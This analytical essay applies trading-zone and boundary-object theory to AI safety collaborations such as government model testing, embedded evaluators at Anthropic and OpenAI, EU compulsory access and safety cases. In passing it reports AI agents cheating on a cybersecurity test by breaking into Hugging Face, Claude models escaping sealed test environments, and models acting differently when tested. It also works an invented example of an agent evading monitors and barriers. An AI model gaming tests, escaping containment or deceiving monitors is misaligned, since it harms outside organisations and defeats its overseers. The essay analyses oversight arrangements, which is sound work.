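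AI safety collaborations such as government testing and policy fellowships are still going on, so an observer can write down a prediction of how they will end and check it later. This is an advantage over finished collaborations, where the ending has to be hidden from whoever makes the prediction.

### When translators become unnecessary

According to the table, a collaboration that relies on ambassadors ends when they leave and no one replaces them. In gravitational-wave physics, ambassadors were instead becoming unnecessary because the first detections were drawing physicists and astronomers into a single enterprise.

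Nothing the ambassadors did or failed to do explains this change, and an observer who had studied only how the physicists and astronomers talked to each other could not have predicted when it would happen. A fractionated zone can therefore also end because there is nothing left to translate, which would be overlooked if every departing ambassador were recorded in the table as a loss. Observers should be able to distinguish the two endings at the next joint decision. The physicists and astronomers no longer need ambassadors if they can settle it directly, but the collaboration has lost its support if the decision stalls or one side makes it alone.

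Collins and colleagues describe the outcome both as two communities merging and as gravitational-wave physics becoming part of astronomy. A merger might produce a new common language, whereas a smaller group that becomes part of a larger one might adopt the larger group's language without anyone forcing it to. The typology has no separate category for this voluntary absorption, so to distinguish it from a merger, an observer would have to check whose terms the next generation of students learns.

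Groups can also cooperate for a long time while staying apart. Cardiff University lists two papers by Rodrigo Ribeiro on interpreters between Japanese and Portuguese in the Brazilian steel industry. One is about three interpreters who had supported the transfer of technology from a Japanese steel company to a Brazilian one for more than thirty years. They had to become fluent in the language of steel-making as well as in both national languages. In the other paper, Ribeiro argues that the language barrier can help keep relations cordial, because interpreters act as buffers between people whose beliefs and customs might clash if they confronted each other directly.

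If Ribeiro is right, teaching everyone the other side's language could make a collaboration less stable. His interpreters also show that a fragile arrangement can last. Theirs held for three decades, although a few resignations could have seriously damaged it at any time. The table gives a reason to ask whether the interpreters were training successors, since we can't tell from their long service.

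### Money and authority as rival explanations

In *Trading zones*, Galison takes his example of the Florida Everglades from Fuller's (2006) doctoral thesis at MIT. Galison says the participants "exploded" in some of their early attempts to talk, before they managed to negotiate over a limited set of recommendations.

The recommendations look like a boundary object, since a farmer and an environmentalist could support the same one for different reasons. If so, the arrangement should last as long as each group can use them, and should weaken if, for example, a long drought forces a choice between crops and wetlands. Galison describes how the negotiation became possible, but not how long it lasted or what strained it. The case is therefore evidence that a fractionated zone can form between hostile groups, but it doesn't test the prediction about how such a zone ends.

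Money could explain this kind of cooperation equally well. California's water programme, CALFED, tried to reconcile the needs of water users with the health of the Bay–Delta ecosystem. *Averting Ecological Collapse in California's Bay–Delta* (Layzer, 2008) puts its funding between 1995 and 2005 at about $3 billion, mostly in state bonds. Around a third went to restoration projects such as fish screens and wetlands, and some of the rest funded a science programme. Water managers and fisheries scientists also worked together on an environmental water account, meant to make it easier to adjust water projects in real time.

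A water manager could treat that account as a budget and a fisheries scientist could treat it as a way to protect fish, so it could have worked as a boundary object. But a programme that spends roughly $300 million a year gives people a reason to keep attending its meetings regardless of what they share.

Disputes over authority are another rival explanation for how a collaboration ends. The Cardiff University list includes a paper by Jenkins on the dolphins that American tuna boats caught by accident. She found that two things hindered a solution: difficulty in combining different kinds of expertise, and tension between institutions over who had the right to decide. The typology addresses the first problem but is much less useful for the second, because two agencies can understand each other perfectly and still both want to make the final decision.

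Part of the reply is that money, law and politics are often the supports named in the table. Payment holds a deliverables contract together, and a law may supply the penalty in an enforced zone. In those cases the typology is consistent with the rival explanation and adds only a description of how the collaboration would decline. The reply is empty if a defender can call any cause a support after the event, so the observer has to name the support in advance.

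The explanations make different predictions when money and the named support disappear at different times. Suppose two regions run similar water accounts, and managers and scientists cooperate voluntarily in both. In one region the state ends its grant, but the account remains useful to both groups and costs little to keep. In the other the grant continues, but a new rule fixes the flow of water in advance, so the scientists can no longer use the account to protect fish. If cooperation depends on money, it should collapse in the first region and continue in the second, whereas the typology predicts the reverse. Jenkins's finding suggests a third comparison, in which the account and the grant both survive but two agencies begin to fight over who controls the water. If cooperation regularly ended in such cases, authority would explain more than either money or type.

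## Voluntary and compulsory testing of company models by governments and outside evaluators

Most outside testing of AI models happens because the companies that built them agree to it. European Union officials have been able to demand access since August 2026. The enforced type of trading zone involves more than a legal duty, so this power alone does not place the European arrangement in that category.

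### A legal duty is only part of it

The galley rowers in Collins and colleagues' example could not leave and did not need to know where the ship was going. A developer legally required to open its model to testers resembles them only in facing a penalty for refusing. It usually understands the purpose of the test very well, because its own engineers run similar tests and its lawyers have read the law.

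A government that compels a test also differs from the galley's masters in that it does so largely because the developer knows more about the model than it does. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives this gap as a reason for admitting evaluators voluntarily. It wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does.

The typology implies that coerced partners will do as little as they can. If a galley rower does the minimum, the ship slows down and the masters notice. But a developer that does the minimum can answer every question truthfully and still leave out a danger that the evaluators did not know to ask about. Minimal effort would therefore be more harmful in testing than on a galley, and harder to detect.

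Secret test questions come a little closer to the galley, but even then the developer knows why it is handing over its model.

### What the government institutes get

In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It would also research evaluation methods with the companies and work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements, which were memoranda of understanding, as not legally binding.

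Either company could therefore walk away without breaking the law. But they signed amid growing pressure for regulation, including a controversial California bill, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted. A company that fears a law may volunteer for testing to show that the law is unnecessary. The timing alone doesn't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic reasoned this way, but it is a reason to treat "voluntary" as a matter of degree, as the typology does.

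The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as additional partners. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or missing safeguards so that CAISI could measure dangerous capabilities thoroughly. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and some testing could happen in classified settings. NIST announced neither a right to publish the results nor a penalty for withdrawing.

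CAISI and the developer both use the test results, so the arrangement does not fit the deliverables model, in which CAISI would only return a score and the developer alone would decide what to do with it. A developer can treat a high score on hacking tasks as a reason to strengthen a safeguard, while a national security official can treat it as an estimate of what a hostile state could do with a similar model. NIST lists both product improvements and a better government understanding of international competition among the benefits. The evaluation therefore works as a boundary object, and the cooperation should last as long as both sides have a use for the results.

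Designing a test together requires more conversation than handing over a model and getting back a score. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the centre, by then under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The test's 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and Scale's research lead worked alongside the centre's staff.

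People who build such a test have to agree on what makes an answer dangerous, and a chemist, a machine-learning engineer and a security official might disagree about that. Some of them probably need interactional expertise in the others' specialties. This is an inference from the task, because FedScoop reports what the partners produced but not how they settled their disagreements.

The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on consent, because no British law obliges companies to give it their models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published evaluations of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI that both institutes had tested before release. Voluntary testing can therefore lead to published results, though the companies could have declined to take part. The institute also supports outside evaluators. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI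 agents, lists the institute as both a donor and a partner.

### Moving evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, criticises this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst failures could happen then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

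Apollo's main example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Collins and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their software contract, that nobody can order a result in advance without knowing what to ask for.

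In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Anthropic let in a team from METR in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, sets out the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

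Anthropic reserves this access for the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report. Its work is close to a deliverable. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

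METR's team looks more like a group of ambassadors. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This kind of exchange is how an outsider would pick up the informal knowledge that reports leave out.

The comparison is imperfect because METR's researchers use similar methods to Anthropic's safety staff, and so probably already knew most of their language. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, researchers in both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data. If the two groups had misunderstood each other because they used different concepts, each would probably have been confident in a different reading.

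METR does more translating when it addresses people outside the industry. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the U.S. Senate on 30 September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. Senators know far less than METR about how a company trains and monitors its models, so METR can act as an ambassador between developers and lawmakers even if its staff need no interpreter at Anthropic.

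Anthropic offers a different comparison, with the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. This comparison includes a duty to scrutinize, which the ambassador type leaves out. The physicists who spent time with astronomers wanted to make cooperation easier and could report the astronomers' wishes sympathetically, but an inspector who did only that would be failing at the job. However, bank inspectors are backed by a regulator that can impose penalties, and METR is not.

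### Restrictions on talking

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, on considerably different terms: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run and expects to test OpenAI's monitoring systems too. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models,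 will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Critics complained that this was much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

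Apollo may publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's account quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

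A company may have good reasons for such a rule, since a remark over lunch can be wrong and an employee may not know that a problem has since been fixed. But for an ambassador, limits on conversation do more damage than redactions. An evaluator has already understood what a redaction hides and can still judge how much it matters, but one who can't talk freely to staff may never learn which questions to ask. Von Arx similarly says that employees show outside researchers their blind spots.

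Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, recounts that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and an outsider can't tell which version is right. But staff who believe the dismissed employees may keep quiet even if the agreements with evaluators allow them to talk.

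No law obliges a developer to stay in any of the arrangements below. The last column is an inference from the typology.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders receive | Who controls publication | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. agreements with five developers | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | No announced rule | Boundary object, with some joint research |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Deliverable |
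| METR at Anthropic | Nearly the access of an internal risk team | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Ambassador and inspector |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, records and approved staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and OpenAI's confirmation of staff statements | Ambassador with restricted contact |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Access to study the inside of models | Goodfire publishes some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's staff | Deliverable |

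Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A purchase would have absorbed the experts, as Collins and colleagues did with their programmer. That might have suited OpenAI's research, but it would have ended any claim that Goodfire was an outside assessor.

Financial ties to a company can weaken an evaluator's independence even if the company doesn't buy the evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations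 from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies and needs their permission to do much of its most valuable work. An evaluator in that position might gradually limit itself to questions that don't put this permission at risk, which would be a step towards the subversive type of trading zone. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that this hasn't happened at METR so far.

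### What has survived so far

The American agreements have outlasted the administration that made them. In 2024 NIST presented them as building on President Biden's executive order on AI. The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name in June 2025, and in 2026 NIST said it had renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. By then the number of companies with agreements had risen from two to five. The British government changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and shifted its focus towards crime and national security, but the institute continued to test company models.

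This is what one would expect of a boundary object. The new administration cared about different risks, but it could use evaluations of the same models for its own purposes, and the companies still got feedback and a point of contact in government. A simpler explanation is that AI companies want to be on good terms with whoever is in power. If so, they would have signed with any administration, however useful the evaluations were. The two explanations would predict different outcomes if a government asked for tests that the companies found useless, or if the companies came to need its goodwill less.

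DualChem survived as well. Scale's partnership with the institute began in February 2025 and lasted through two changes of the institute's name before producing its first test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the latest name follows an executive order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Officials can adopt the new term without changing how they design a chemistry test.

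By November 2026 the centre was under more serious strain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* adds that the centre had lost two directors since April and had published none of its regular assessments since about August. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so those details need confirmation. The centre was still issuing guidance in October, when it and two other agencies advised developers on what to do when an AI agent escapes its controls during training or testing.

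A durable collaboration should survive losing two directors, but it is too early to say whether this one has. The change in reporting could matter more. If results go to the White House and no longer reach the public, the companies and the administration can still use them, but outside researchers and Congress can't. The government has also said little about its newer plans. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the White House had still not released the text. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what companies have agreed to or how they could leave.

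Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 and later resumed them. That same month it disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. The pause shows that Anthropic can stop the testing, though it does not show bad faith, since a cautious regulator might well have ordered the same pause. The evaluations resumed because Anthropic still wanted them, and an arrangement that depends on one partner's wishes can end at any interruption, even after surviving many. Other outside work continued in the meantime, and METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

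The September pledges give a better comparison, because two companies made similar promises within hours or days of each other and then carried them out differently. Reuters had reported that both at first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR most of what Amodei had described, while OpenAI brought in credible organisations but gave them narrower access. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme because nobody was forcing the company to act, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

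OpenAI presented its programme as support for a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. It encourages each company to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, which is easier than fulfilling a pledge of employee-like access. A company that has made both promises can choose to be judged by the weaker one, because neither is enforceable.

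OpenAI was under some pressure, however. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued the company in the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. This again looks like a voluntary zone inside a coercive one. The lawsuit may have made OpenAI more eager to show that outsiders were checking its work, but it also gave the company's lawyers a reason to limit what those outsiders were told.

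### What compulsion adds

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no voluntary agreement provides. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to establish whether the provider is obeying the law, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has since issued its first binding requests for information.

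The Act also requires the Commission to state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for any request for access, along with the fines for refusing. A request for information must likewise state its purpose. Providers therefore have a right to know what the testing is for, unlike the rowers in the galley, whose ignorance of the purpose makes it such an extreme case. European testing is enforced in that leaving carries a penalty, but it is otherwise fairly close to an ordinary professional exchange. Before making a formal request, the Commission may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider, where the two sides could learn each other's language.

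The Commission needs people who can tell whether an answer is complete. METR earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. So one small organisation works inside Anthropic by invitation, takes donations from the British institute and helps European officials prepare to use compulsory powers. This improves the Commission's questions, because METR's staff know what a developer is likely to have in its records. But a few resignations at METR could weaken several arrangements at once.

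Illinois will use a different form of compulsion, requiring annual audits from 2028. An audit compares what a company does with a standard written beforehand, so it resembles a deliverable. The typology suggests that an audit would fail when a developer's safety plan leaves out a danger, because the auditor could confirm that the developer had followed every step without asking whether the plan was complete. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, Illinois could also see the conflict of interest that worries critics of Accenture's role at Anthropic, and the required audits might not be thorough.

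Mandates may also determine whether competent auditors exist. An earlier METR statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, said that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anyone. Any expansion of its auditing work depended partly on governments requiring access and on companies being willing to grant it. An organisation is more likely to hire and train people for work the law requires every year than for work a company might cancel. Mandates would therefore give auditing a supply of newcomers, which none of the pilots at OpenAI can guarantee.

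### Candour and convenience

Supporters of voluntary access can argue that companies reveal more to evaluators they have invited than they would to an enforcer. Some evidence supports this. Developers have provided CAISI with models that lack their usual safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each let METR spend three weeks attacking the internal systems that monitor their AI agents, and METR found new vulnerabilities both times. A company that expected a fine for each weakness would have had good reason to offer less revealing access. Employees might also speculate freely in interviews with a visiting researcher but answer an official through a lawyer.

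The opposing view is that companies open up only while it suits them. OpenAI's approved lists of staff show that a voluntary arrangement can be as guarded as a legal one. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave the three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack two days on site, and that later visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered markedly less reliable than people. OpenAI invited them back twice, which suggests some growth in trust, but it decided how long they stayed.

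METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the hardest case for either side to cite as support. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year or so earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to the Associated Press story on KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The findings were awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace, but the company let METR publish them.

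But Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than they ideally should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is about safety and would also apply to a government report, even if testing were compulsory, since officials also have to protect trade secrets and dangerous information.

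The finding also may not have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may be pleased to hear that its technology is improving twice as fast. McCandlish also said the study had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it, so it can't show how the new embedded arrangement handles a dispute. A finding that hurt the company commercially, such as evidence that a profitable model should not be on sale, would be a much better test.

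The candour argument seems right about what a willing company can offer, but it seems a weak reason to rely on willingness. Technical staff can be open with a researcher they trust and guarded with an official, but only a law can ensure that someone is still able to question them if the company stops cooperating. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access is of little use if the findings do not affect decisions. An evaluator who depends on an invitation is poorly placed to insist that they do. Voluntary and compulsory testing can also coexist, since a developer that knows the Commission can demand its records may find it easier to show them to METR first.

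It is too early to compare the results, because the European powers are only months old. Evidence from the voluntary pilots will come sooner. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks, so OpenAI will soon have to decide whether to renew them. If Apollo publishes a damaging report and OpenAI invites it back on equal or better terms, that would be strong evidence against the claim that voluntary access lasts only while it is convenient. The claim would look much stronger if OpenAI renewed only its agreements with assessors whose findings it liked.

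## Cooperating through a shared document: safety cases and compute thresholds

A government and a company can keep testing models together for different reasons, as long as both have a use for the results. Some people in AI safety hope that a shared document or number can help a wider range of groups, including scientists, lawyers and legislators, cooperate in the same way. Whether this is possible depends on what counts as a boundary object, and the scholars who introduced that term meant something narrower by it than many people do now.

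### Specimens, collectors and theorists

Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley in 1908. Her first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment limits where species live and affects their evolution. He needed many animals, each with an exact record of its capture, so he depended on amateur collectors, trappers and farmers who did not need his theories.

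Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, attribute the museum's success partly to standard methods. Collectors recorded the habitat and time of each capture in a fixed-format notebook, and they could follow the rules without agreeing on what the records were for. The methods lasted. When Star and Griesemer were writing, Berkeley's field manuals still resembled Grinnell's course handouts from 1913.

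The other was the boundary object, which is loosely structured when the groups use it together and more tightly structured when a single group works with it. For example, a collector might value a preserved bird as a piece of California's nature saved for posterity, while Grinnell could use the same bird to help map the limits of a species.

Star and Griesemer found four kinds of boundary object at the museum but did not claim the list was complete. The last column gives a possible counterpart for each in AI safety.

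| Kind | What it is | Example at the museum | Possible counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | An indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The specimen collection | A shared library of test results |
| Ideal type | A description too general to fit any single case exactly | The concept of a species | The phrase "AI safety" |
| Coincident boundary | One outline that groups fill with different contents | California, which collectors mapped by campsites and trails and biologists by ecological zones | A threshold for training compute |
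| Standardised form | A fixed layout for recording information at scattered sites | The form for each captured animal | A template for a safety case |

Not everyone collaborated because of these objects. Trappers sold animals to the museum for money, so a specimen was closer to a deliverable for them. Star and Griesemer also recognise that one group can coerce or silence another instead of finding an object that suits both, though they believe that imposed protocols are sure to fail. Their case can't establish that, because they studied a single successful museum and had much fuller records of its director and patron than of its amateur collectors.

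### A stricter test

Two decades later, in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star (2010) complained that most people who used the term had taken up only interpretive flexibility, the idea that different groups can understand the same thing differently. They had neglected the work the groups needed to do with the object and how people moved between a loose shared version and their own more specific ones. The French version, *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010), adds in its abstract that the concept is not useful at every scale. Interpretive flexibility alone is a very weak requirement, since two strangers can read the same poem differently without cooperating on anything.

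Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, had already objected to calling everything that passes between groups a boundary object. She spent a year studying a team designing a museum exhibition. Boundary objects usually depend on established standards, as Grinnell's specimens did, but the designers were new to working together and had none. They used sketches and other documents to work out what their standards should be. Lee calls these boundary negotiating artifacts, and thinks a collaboration may rely on them more when its work is new and less as the work becomes routine.

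Together with Collins and colleagues' warning about loose use, these objections suggest a test with three conditions:

- Each group does its own work with the object.
- The object stays the same when it passes from one group to another.
- The cooperation would stop if the object disappeared and nobody replaced it.

None of these scholars sets out the test in this form. The requirements about use and sameness come from the 1989 definition, while the requirement that cooperation depend on the object serves to check whether the label explains anything.

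An example that Star and Griesemer mention in passing shows why dependence matters. People in Mongolia used fossils in geomancy, a form of divination, and sometimes dissolved and drank them. Visiting palaeontologists wanted the same fossils for research. Each group had its own use for the fossils, but they competed for them instead of cooperating, and the local people guarded the fossil beds against the scientists.

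Dependence is the hardest condition to check because it concerns what would happen if people no longer had the shared object. The best evidence comes from cases where people lost such an object or stopped using it, and others could see whether they kept working together.

### What different groups do with a safety case

A safety case is a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that such reports are already common in aviation and nuclear power. They think safety cases could help AI companies regulate themselves and help governments regulate those companies.

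Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four forms the argument can take. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to the judgement of credible AI advisers.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new AI agent is unlikely to escape from the sealed computer system in which it is training. In this invented example, tests suggest that the agent tries to escape in one task out of 10,000. A monitor misses 1% of these attempts, and the barriers around the system fail against 10% of the attempts that the monitor misses. The chance of an escape in any one task is therefore

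0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. If training involves 100 million tasks, the developer should expect about ten escapes.

An engineer would use this argument to decide what to fix. Halving either the monitor's error rate or the barriers' failure rate would halve the expected number of escapes, so the engineer could choose whichever was cheaper. A regulator would compare the ten expected escapes with the number the law allows.

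A basic scientist might instead question the 1% figure. The developer measured it with staged escape attempts, but an agent that was really trying to hide might get past the monitor half the time, and training would then produce about 500 escapes. A scientist with no interest in approving or selling this agent could still work on the research problem of whether staged attempts resemble real ones.

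Some AI safety researchers have proposed a trading zone in which applied scientists would collect evidence for a safety case, policymakers would use it to set legal standards, and basic scientists would study the gaps in its argument. The groups could begin without a common language. But these researchers accept that nobody can yet write an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced and dangerous system, so the document meant to hold the trading zone together is still largely hypothetical.

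The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the estimated chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year, and publishes guidance on how to calculate it. Engineers can make the calculation because they have a mature theory of how reactors work. AI developers have no comparable theory of when an agent will try to escape. In the invented example, changing one assumption about the agent's behaviour changed the number of escapes fiftyfold.

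Researchers can still use an incomplete safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out an argument that a developer might make for a system trained through debate, where two AI systems debate the answer to a question and a human judge decides which to reward. The sketch is meant to show researchers which steps in the argument still lack support. Anthropic also published sketches in 2024, noting that a full safety case would need much more detail about measurements and experiments and could easily run to hundreds of pages.

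OpenAI has begun to apply the idea of safety cases to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes true safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines include approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and an exercise in which staff imagine beforehand how a run could go wrong.

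Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One reason to agree is that a list of precautions lacks the structure of an argument. In the example of the escaping agent, a list would record that the developer had installed a monitor and barriers. An argument would also have to address whether an agent that can deceive the monitor is more likely to get through the barriers. If it is, multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate the chance of escape.

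OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### Do safety cases pass the test?

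Safety cases come closest to meeting the condition about use. Researchers already use sketches to find open problems, and engineers at OpenAI need documentation to continue their work. A regulator could use a safety case as evidence for a decision, as nuclear regulators do.

Groups that use safety cases do not all mean the same kind of document. The UK institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted, requires a valid argument about a given application in a given environment. A research sketch deliberately leaves out much of the evidence, and OpenAI's guidelines describe practices that should become part of a future case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) approaches the subject from safety assurance, the discipline that developed safety cases for older industries, and finds significant limitations in the alignment community's work on them. An assurance specialist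 and an alignment researcher could therefore both endorse safety cases while expecting quite different documents.

Cooperation does not yet depend on safety cases. OpenAI trained many models before it called for safety cases, and governments tested some of those models without waiting for a complete safety case. Under Lee's distinction, AI safety cases are closer to boundary negotiating artifacts than to boundary objects. People are using drafts and guidelines to settle what a safety case should contain, and this may or may not produce a standard document.

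A law could make cooperation depend on safety cases by forbidding training without one. The penalty for breaking the law would also hold the collaboration together, making it hard to tell how much the document itself contributed. The clearest evidence would come if the law lapsed. If developers kept writing full cases and regulators kept reading them, the document would have been useful to both. A return to short summaries would suggest that developers had been writing full cases only to avoid the penalty.

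Each group also has its own reason to give up on safety cases. Engineers would lose interest if a case took months to write while the model changed every week, because the document would describe decisions they had already made. Scientists could do little with an argument if its evidence was secret.

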